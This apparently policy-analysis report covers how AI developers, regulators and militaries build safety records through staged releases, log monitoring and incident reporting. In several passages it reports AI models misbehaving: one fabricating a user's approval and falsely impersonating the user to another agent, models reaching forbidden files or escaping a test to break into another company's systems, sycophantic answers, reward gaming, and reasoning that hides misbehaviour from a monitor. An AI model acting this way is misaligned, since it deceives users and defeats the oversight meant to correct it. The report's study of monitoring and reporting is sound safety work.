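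The largest gap may be the near misses that nobody formally investigated. The National Interest's *Fact* reports that pilots over Iraq released chaff, manoeuvred sharply and called radar controllers to escape Patriot radar locks. These encounters appear among the 11 or 12 engagements only if they led to an attack. Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991, which people blamed on the automatic mode misclassifying and misidentifying aircraft. Investigating those reports could have given the Army 12 years to fix the problem before it killed anyone.

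## What AI developers learn from limited releases

The Army had little more than anecdotes about most of the Patriot's close calls. By contrast, a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can log every task, search the logs for near misses and withdraw a faulty version within a day or so. Developers of general-purpose models build a safety record from these logs, usually releasing a model first to their own staff, then to selected customers or a small share of the public, and then to everyone.

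### Who gets a new model first

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a safety framework, a policy on the tests and safeguards models need as they become more capable. Both companies report the results for each major model in a "system card".

OpenAI's framework required safeguards for GPT-6 Astra even for use inside the company, because Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra first had to pass tests of whether it stayed within the limits people set for it. Staff then used it under restrictions before OpenAI released it more widely within the company as a coding agent. Automated monitors checked every task in which it used tools and could alert people to stop it.

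OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents broke into another organisation's systems during a test of hacking skill. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks and delayed parts of Astra's release. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers before expanding access.

Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use the model in February 2026, according to hugobowne's notes on the system card. It then gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity and said it would use the findings when releasing later models. In June it released a successor in two forms. The public version, Fable 5, passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general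 use* (2026). Mythos 5, for trusted partners, is the same model with fewer of these safeguards.

Nubank, a digital bank, first tests its AI customer-service agents on simulated customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that 100 simulated conversations take less than ten minutes and have exposed agents that failed to use their tools properly. The simulation replaces any tool that would change a customer's account, so it can't show what the bank's real systems would do. Nubank therefore also evaluates new versions with real customers.

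| System | First users | What the developer looks for before wider access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Staff, under restrictions | Passing results on alignment tests, and safeguards judged sufficient against severe harm |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Staff and outside testers | Acceptable assessments of weapons, AI-research and misalignment risks, with safeguards on dangerous subjects |
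| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Staff, outside testers, then vetted users | The same assessments, plus vetting of each user |
| Customer-service agents (Nubank) | Simulated customers | No serious faults in simulation, then good results with real customers |

These conditions depend mostly on tests and on judgements about safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* sets no minimum number of trouble-free tasks that the model had to complete before release. By contrast, the FAA required a set number of engine hours before twin-engine airliners could fly longer routes.

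Releasing the model in two forms also splits its safety record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that about half of Fable 5.1's runs switched to an older model in one set of adversarial coding tests. Ordinary work probably triggers the switch less often. But public use of Fable will provide little evidence about how Mythos handles dangerous requests, because Fable passes many of them to another model.

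### What early users and monitors found

While monitoring its own staff's work, Anthropic caught Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions to finish tasks. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model quoted an approval the user had never written. In another, a second agent refused to post a code review without an order from the user. Fable 5.1 started a new agent, falsely told it that the user was speaking, and ordered it to post the review. An automated check blocked that command.

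Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, which could still mean almost 100 cases per million. Nearly all the cases it found were near misses, which a developer can study without anyone having been hurt.

An outside partner found a problem that Anthropic's own tests had missed. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 used a flaw in the test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Now that the partner knew what to look for, it searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing without anyone noticing. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity because the model had not hidden its actions or changed anything outside the test.

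Monitoring also has gaps. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, says that roughly half of agent activity reached one of the company's main monitors. After a second automated stage removed false alarms, researchers read about 50 cases a week. A tester from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

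### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in 2025 shows that a limited release can gather plenty of evidence and still miss the problem. The update made several changes to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, including training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that together they weakened the main training signal that had kept the model from being too agreeable.

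Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no launch test for excessive agreeableness, and it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions when it decided to launch.

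The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon reported that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT provided them. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

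A larger A/B test might only have made OpenAI more confident in the model. The company had trained the model partly to win users' approval, then used that approval as evidence that the model was good. A flattering answer that earned a thumbs-up counted as a success in both training and testing, so the test recorded some bad answers as good ones. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

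The company said it would block a launch over behaviour problems, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B results looked good. It added tests for excessive agreeableness, promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some updates first. It also promised to announce small updates, since it had not announced this one in advance.

The rollback was fast because the fault was common and easy to see. Other faults can last much longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons were not running on the contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A filter that isn't running raises no alarms, so its alarm log would look the same as if nobody had asked for anything dangerous.

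### How people use agents as they gain experience

Developers also study how people supervise agents, which they can't learn by testing a model alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with the company's coding agent Claude Code, as well as 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models.

| Measure in Claude Code | Earlier or newer users | Later or experienced users |
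|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user lets the agent act without approving each step | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Length of the longest 0.1% of turns | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |

A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages, and the typical one lasted only about 45 seconds.

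Anthropic interprets the first two rows as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, and a rise in both automatic approval and interruptions is more reassuring than a rise in automatic approval alone. But it doesn't rule out automation bias. People often interrupted because the agent was slow or because they already had what they needed, so not every interruption means they caught a mistake. To find out whether experienced users catch more of the serious mistakes, a researcher would have to insert known errors and count how many each group stopped.

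The comparison may also mix up learning and selection. People who reach 750 sessions chose to keep using the agent, and they may have trusted it more from the start. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions.

Cursor, which makes another coding tool, uses an automated reviewer to decide which of its coding agent's risky actions to allow. Cursor reports that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. The agent can often find a safer way to continue after a block, and only about 7% of chats that use the reviewer interrupt the user at all.

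High-stakes use was uncommon in Anthropic's data. Nearly half of the actions by other companies' agents were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Agents did retrieve patients' medical records and trade cryptocurrency, though Anthropic could not tell which trades were real. It judged that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and that 73% had some human involvement. Humans were involved less often in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%).

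Another Claude model assigned these labels, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic compared its labels with automatic records and found that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code did contain code changes. Labels for harmful actions may be harder to check, because those actions may not leave such a simple record.

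### Models replaced within months

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks later. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, says OpenAI's GPT-6.1 existed within days of Astra's release. Anthropic's August risk report covered events up to 15 July, and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says a one-month delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

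A popular model can handle a huge number of tasks in 12 weeks and so build a large record, but that record can't include harm that takes longer to develop. For example, a user might become dependent on a chatbot over a year, and by then the company may have replaced the model several times.

Part of an old model's record carries over to a new one. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave by replaying old conversations with it. They compared these forecasts with a much simpler one, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model. Their method was more accurate for 11 of 20 kinds but no more accurate on average, because many rates had hardly changed.

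Of the 11 kinds of behaviour whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted 8 more accurately than the previous model's rates did. Its one very large error was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training process that first appeared in GPT-5.1. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the rate in real use was 35.2. The previous model's record is therefore a reasonable first guess, but a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change.

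Even a single model's record covers changing conditions. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions during that time, so those changes, users or both could have caused the variation.

### How many tasks would support one severe failure in a million?

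A developer has to choose a unit before it can calculate a failure rate. Car safety can be measured per mile, but an agent's work could be counted in messages, actions, tasks or hours. If a typical task takes 200 actions, one severe failure per million actions is one per 5,000 tasks, so the same record can sound 200 times safer when reported per action. Tasks are closer to what users care about, but they range from fixing a typo to rebuilding a company's database. Anthropic also can't reliably tell which actions by other companies' agents belong to the same task.

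Suppose a developer settles on tasks and wants 95% confidence that its agent causes at most one severe failure per million. By the 3/n rule, it needs 3 million independent tasks without a severe failure, as long as it would have noticed every failure. If it notices only a fraction d of them, it needs 3 million divided by d:

| Share of severe failures detected (d) | Tasks needed with no recorded severe failure |
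|---|---|
| 100% | 3 million |
| 50% | 6 million |
| 10% | 30 million |
| 1% | 300 million |

Large developers can easily reach the first few of these totals. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the April 2025 update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a hundred of them had given an agent one task a week, agents would have received 5 million tasks a week. At a rate of one severe failure per million tasks, there would have been about five severe failures a week.

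The detection rate is much harder to establish than the number of tasks. People reading 50 logs a week would take more than 1,100 years to read 3 million, so automated monitors have to check nearly all the logs. A developer can test a monitor by planting known failures in the logs. If the monitor finds 90 out of 100, it probably detects between 82% and 95% of failures like those. It may do much worse on kinds of failure that the developer never thought to plant.

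The evidence on Astra depends heavily on how well OpenAI's monitor detects misbehaviour. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged neither model at the highest level, which covers actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. Even if the replays matched real use and the monitor missed nothing, 54,218 tasks would only put the upper bound on the rate of such actions at about 1 in 18,000. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the card to stress that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

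The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than Sol's. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. A gap that large seems unlikely for conspicuous acts such as deleting data, which a monitor can recognise without reading the reasoning. It is more plausible for deliberately poor work, which can look like an honest mistake.

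A search of old logs has the same limitation. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified three security incidents, or about 1 in 47,000. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether the company could confirm that there were no others. The count of three is only a minimum unless Anthropic knows how many incidents its review would have missed.

### The case for and against early release

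The April 2025 update is a good argument for releasing models early. OpenAI had used every kind of test in its process, but only learned that the model was too agreeable within two days of finishing the rollout. It could then add a test for this before people relied on later models for more serious work. Developers also can't learn how people's supervision changes over hundreds of sessions until people have used a model that much.

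Users, however, bear the risk. People who opened ChatGPT that weekend had not agreed to test anything, and some may have been unwell. Restoring the old model protected them from further bad advice but could not undo decisions they had already made. Asking for volunteers is fairer, but volunteers who enjoy trying new software may be less vulnerable than the people most likely to be harmed. Early release is easiest to defend when users know about it, failures are easy to notice and their effects can be reversed. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, the effects may be irreversible, which is a good reason to limit access to vetted users even though developers will learn little from them about what attackers would do.

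A record of everyday use also provides much less evidence about critical uses than its size suggests. If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, 3 million actions without a severe failure include only about 24,000 irreversible ones. This raises the upper bound on the failure rate from one in a million for all actions to about 1 in 8,000 for irreversible actions. To support a bound of one in a million for irreversible actions alone, the developer would need about 375 million total actions without a severe failure, assuming perfect detection. Even then, most of the irreversible actions might be emails to customers, which have little in common with shutting down part of a power grid.

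## How incident reports become usable safety data

A developer can learn from its own logs, but other people learn of a failure only if somebody reports it. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* calls one TWA crash "an accident waiting to happen". In autumn 1974 another airline's crew, approaching Washington, misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and barely missed a mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. Six weeks later the TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

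To turn separate failures into a record others can use, an industry has to agree on what counts as an incident. People need a duty or an incentive to report, and protection if the report reveals their own mistake. Reports need a common format so analysts can compare them, and somebody has to investigate the serious ones. Calculating a failure rate also requires data on exposure, meaning how much the systems were used. None of the main reporting schemes for AI has all of these.

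### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

After the TWA crash, the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has run since April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can use it to report anything they think made flying less safe.

The FAA provides most of the money, but NASA runs the system. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and NASA can't, so pilots have less to fear from telling NASA about a mistake. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for more detail before they remove anything that identifies the person. A federal regulation, which NASA (2016) quotes, bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes, which the programme does not cover.

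Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of from another source, but it will not fine or suspend a pilot who reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. This gives a pilot who accidentally strays into restricted airspace a good reason to report it promptly.

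ASRS analysts have more than 175,000 hours of combined flying experience, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, so they can often recognise a hazard from a single report. One report from the first crew in 1974 might have been enough to expose the confusing instruction. NASA (2017) describes the system as a way to notice "weak" signals and suggest hypotheses, not as a tool for enforcement, whistleblowing or "Big Data". Unlike whistleblowers, who usually accuse someone else of wrongdoing, many ASRS reporters describe their own errors.

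Airlines also run their own reporting programmes in partnership with the FAA and usually a union. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 such programmes at 262 operators.

### Why report counts are not failure rates

ASRS can't show how often a mistake happens, because people choose whether to report it. Pilots are more likely to report a mistake if they fear a penalty, and two pilots and a controller may all report the same event. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* adds that each report gives only the reporter's view of what happened.

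Suppose 1,000 near misses happen in one year and crews report 10% of them. The next year there are 600, but crews trust the system more and report 30%. Reports rise from 100 to 180 while near misses fall by 40%. Dividing reports by the number of flights would not correct this, because the analyst still doesn't know what share of near misses crews reported.

The share of harmful events that staff report can be very low. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' incident reports with patients' medical records. Staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients, often because they did not consider the event reportable. A clearer definition of a reportable event might therefore have greatly increased the number of reports without any change in care.

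The same method would work for AI. Outside reviewers could read a random sample of a developer's logs, find the incidents themselves, and check how many the developer had reported. If they found 50 and the developer had reported 40 of them, the developer's reports would be missing about a fifth of incidents like those. Without such a check, a regulator that penalises high counts will mostly penalise the companies that look hardest for their own failures.

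### The US crash order for automated vehicles

NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers automated driving systems such as Waymo's and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver keeps watch. Companies must report any sufficiently serious crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

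Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes after which a vehicle needs towing, and companies must report many lesser crashes by the middle of the following month. The time limit starts when a company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day.

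An earlier version of the order gave companies only one day to report the worst crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency dropped this deadline because its staff often did not follow up for several days. Companies also tended to call the agency right away about the most notable crashes, so extending the deadline probably did little harm.

The order has produced the largest public collection of AI incident reports that companies are legally required to file. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) lists 106 companies under the order and forecasts 9,574 reports a year, including updates. The agency says the Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations, and it publishes new data every month. However, companies can ask it to withhold the software version, the written description of the crash, and whether the car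 was within its intended operating conditions. An assessor needs these details to judge whether a crash is evidence about the current software or about a new city.

In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to reinstate the approval the agency needs to collect the reports, and said it planned to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It had rejected requests to add near misses and mileage. The order therefore doesn't require companies to report incidents like those of November 2026, when Waymo's cars entered a closed freeway but hit nothing.

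NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies. That is a fair reason to start with crash descriptions, since a single one can reveal a fault, but a weaker reason to leave out mileage, which fleet operators already know. If all 67 companies that NHTSA expects to report crashes of automated driving systems spent two hours a month reporting mileage, they would add about 1,600 hours a year to the 19,208 that the agency estimates for the whole order, or about 8%.

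Crash counts are easy to misread without mileage. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that a company whose cars automatically send it crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. A robotaxi operator will learn of nearly every collision, while the maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may never hear of some. The 2025 amendment also removed some minor crashes from the count, so a fall in reports after June 2025 would not prove the cars had become safer. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the agency for not tackling underreporting and for no longer requiring reports of Level 2 crashes when a tow was the only reporting trigger.

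Two bills in Congress would require data on miles driven. The SELF DRIVE Act would replace the order with a national database and require quarterly mileage reports for at least five years, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Data Act* would require reports of both mileage and unplanned stops (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin). Holland & Knight reported in June 2026 that the transport legislation passed so far by the House committee responsible for vehicle safety included no major provisions on automated vehicles.

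### Incident duties in the EU and California

Only one of the EU AI Act's two duties to report serious incidents has practical effect so far. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, to report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

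The second duty applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) said it would apply from August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments moved the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The delay formally covers only chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The incident duty is in a later chapter, but in practice it has nothing to apply to until those sections take effect, because they include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

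California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. McGuireWoods (2025) gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of incident:

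- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

The law also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. Lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

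In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal hacking evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU AI Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so an agent's escape might not qualify if it caused no such harm.

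Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it. It would make sense for the law to cover escapes from test environments and unauthorised access to other people's systems, whether or not anyone is hurt. Such near misses are likely to be far more common than disasters, and developers can fix their causes before someone dies.

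| Scheme | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who sees it | In force, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order | 106 named companies | A crash above a set severity | 5 days, or the following month | NHTSA, and the public with some details removed | Yes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes |
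| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | A serious incident | 15 days, or less for deaths and critical infrastructure | National authorities, or the AI Office for some providers | Not in practice until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; the public may also report | A critical safety incident, usually with actual harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | State officials, with yearly public summaries | Yes |
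| AI Incident Database | Anyone, with editors checking | Harm or near harm in a published account | None | Everyone | Voluntary |
| OECD monitor | Software that searches the news | News of an actual or potential harm | None | Everyone | Voluntary |

Neither the EU nor California has yet produced a public record that anyone could use to compare models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had recorded, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed in response. The request suggests that the companies' earlier reports had not given the Commission a full count.

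California will publish its first summary in 2027, with the incidents anonymised and combined. A developer would learn almost nothing about what to fix from a total of four incidents, for example. ASRS also removes names, but it publishes the accounts themselves, so a pilot at one airline can learn from a mistake at another. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so developers may soon have to describe one event under several definitions.

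### Databases built from public reports

The AI Incident Database and the AI monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) use published accounts, so they don't depend on companies to report incidents. Anyone can submit an account to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group accounts of the same event into one incident. The OECD uses software to find and group news stories. Both are useful for finding examples of what can go wrong, including kinds of failure that no law covers.

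Incident counts based on news reports are poor guides to how often AI fails. If fifty articles cover one robotaxi crash, and the software that groups articles by incident fails to match them, it will count the crash more than once. Journalists also write more about chatbots and famous companies than about a faulty inspection system in a factory. If the number of reported incidents doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, people may have used it twice as much, or reporters may have become more interested in it.

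Comparing two incident databases can sometimes show roughly how many incidents both have missed. Suppose one database has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 20 are in both. The second database has found a third of the first one's incidents. If it finds a third of all incidents, the total is about 150. The two databases together contain 90, so about 60 are missing from both. This method works only if the databases are independent. Two that rely on the same newspapers will overlap too much, which makes the estimated total too low. Company logs and customer complaints would be a better pair.

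A common format would make the matching easier. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) proposes 29 pieces of information for each incident, seven of them mandatory. The EU's draft guidance on high-risk systems is intended to be consistent with this framework, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. A shared format would help people compare incidents across countries, but it would not supply the missing exposure data.

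### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medicine has had reporting duties for much longer and provides some of the best evidence on how soon AI products develop problems. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by November 2024 and linked 60 of them, or 6.3%, to 182 recalls. The most common reason for recall was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

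About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. That share could be high partly because the FDA had cleared many of the devices recently, and a device that has been on sale for six months can't have had a recall in its third year. If the FDA had cleared devices at a steady pace over four years and the risk of a recall stayed the same as devices aged, about 44% of recalls would still have fallen in a device's first year. To test whether new devices are riskier, a researcher would have to divide the recalls at each age by the number of devices that had reached that age.

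Lee and colleagues also found that recalls were concentrated among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or their data. The FDA's usual route to clearance does not require a clinical trial if a device is similar enough to one already on sale. A trial would plausibly have caught some of the errors, since such trials measure diagnostic mistakes.

The study can't show how many recalls validation would have prevented, though. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may have rushed their products to market, as the study suggests, or they may have sold many more units and had better systems for finding faults. A fault has far more chances to appear in a device used in 1,000 hospitals than in one used in five hospitals. A recall happens only when somebody notices a problem and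 acts on it, so a device with no recalls may be safe, rarely used or poorly monitored.

The FDA would learn more if it required clinical validation before clearing a device and asked makers to report how often doctors use it. Validation would catch faults before they affect patients, and usage counts would let the FDA calculate the rates of recalls and complaints per use.

### What armed forces could share

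The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and a public database would miss most military incidents. Armed forces have good reasons for secrecy, since an enemy who learned which patterns confuse a targeting system could use them. But an air force could still privately tell its country's navy, or a close ally, about a fault their systems share.

Military aviation already has much of what is needed. US forces usually run a safety investigation separately from any legal one and can promise witnesses that commanders will not use their statements to punish them. NATO has agreements on investigating accidents involving military aircraft, missiles and drones (STANAG 3531) and on exchanging the resulting safety information (STANAG 3101). Allies could therefore already learn about an AI failure that contributed to such an accident.

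Near misses are less likely to be recorded than accidents that cause harm. US forces classify mishaps mainly by injuries and the cost of damage. If a classifier labels an airliner as a missile and an operator overrules it, nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. Allies could agree on categories based on what the system did, such as identifying a target wrongly, acting outside its permitted area, or failing to stop when told to. They could grade each incident by how much harm it could have caused, and count how many identifications the system had made in total.

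A classified repository could hold the full account, including sensor data and software versions, for people with clearance. A shorter version could omit the location, the unit and the exact trigger but still let other users learn that a certain kind of sensor gives false tracks when similar radars operate close together. Forces could withhold details that an enemy might exploit until engineers had fixed the fault, but they should warn other users of the same system immediately.

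In 1991, a warning about the Patriot missile system's clock error was shared, but crews never got a usable instruction from it. To prevent such failures, a repository would need staff with the authority to send a specific order to every affected unit and to check that it arrived.

Rival states will share much less. In *AI and International Stability*, Horowitz and Scharre (2021) suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement that set rules for naval encounters at sea. Such an agreement would help governments explain an accident before the other side mistook it for an attack, which requires only a few facts about one event. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) commits endorsing states to test their systems and guard against failures, but it does not require them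 to report failures to each other.

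## How militaries test and monitor the AI they field

Armed forces can share only the failures they have recorded, and building a record is harder for them than for a robotaxi company. Waymo's cars drive the same streets every day, and a collision is easy to recognise. An army may go years without fighting, then fight somewhere it has never trained, against an enemy who uses decoys and jamming to exploit its systems' weaknesses.

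Even after a strike, the attackers often don't know whether they hit the right target. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets, and investigators later establish what was at 300 of them. They find that the system was right about 270, or 90% of the sites they checked. Its accuracy over all 1,000 could still be anything from 27% to 97%, because nobody knows what was at the other 700. If the investigators had chosen the 300 at random, they could estimate its overall accuracy at between about 87% and 93%. In a war they usually have to check the sites they can reach, which may not be typical. They also have no list of the real targets that the system missed.

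Secrecy keeps the results from many people who could find mistakes in them, including most outside researchers. But armed forces have advantages too. Commanders can order every unit to keep logs, and testers on a training range know what every object is.

### What the US rules require

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the main US rules for autonomous weapons and for semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The armed services must test both kinds under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who takes countermeasures. They must also retest a weapon when its software changes, and watch for changes in its surroundings that call for more tests. The Pentagon's independent testing office directs how much data the services collect after the initial tests.

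Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. If its algorithms, targets or operating environment later change enough to fall outside that approval, it needs both reviews again.

These rules would produce much of the evidence for a safety track record, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will avoid unintended attacks, but it gives no failure rate or minimum amount of testing. Officials set the minimum thresholds for reliability.

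The exemptions also let some dangerous systems skip the senior reviews. Supervised weapons that defend a base or a ship against sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment don't need these reviews, but they do need the tests. A Patriot battery guarding a base against missiles would probably be exempt, even though Patriots doing that job shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. The statutory text in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires notification of these waivers.

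The directive covers only weapons, so software that recommends targets to a human commander may fall outside it, even though a mistaken recommendation can lead to the same strike as an autonomous weapon's mistake. The boundary is unclear because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons with software that identifies targets and alerts an operator to them. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

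### The push for speed in 2026

In January 2026, the Pentagon issued a new AI strategy directing its chief digital and AI officer to make sure vendors can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes the strategy as making this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition". As a purchasing criterion, the target does not by itself require commanders to use each new model in combat within a month.

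The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, including those for testing. The chief digital and AI officer must report monthly on how fast the main projects deploy new systems, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board's power might extend to parts of it, although the directive has its own waiver procedure.

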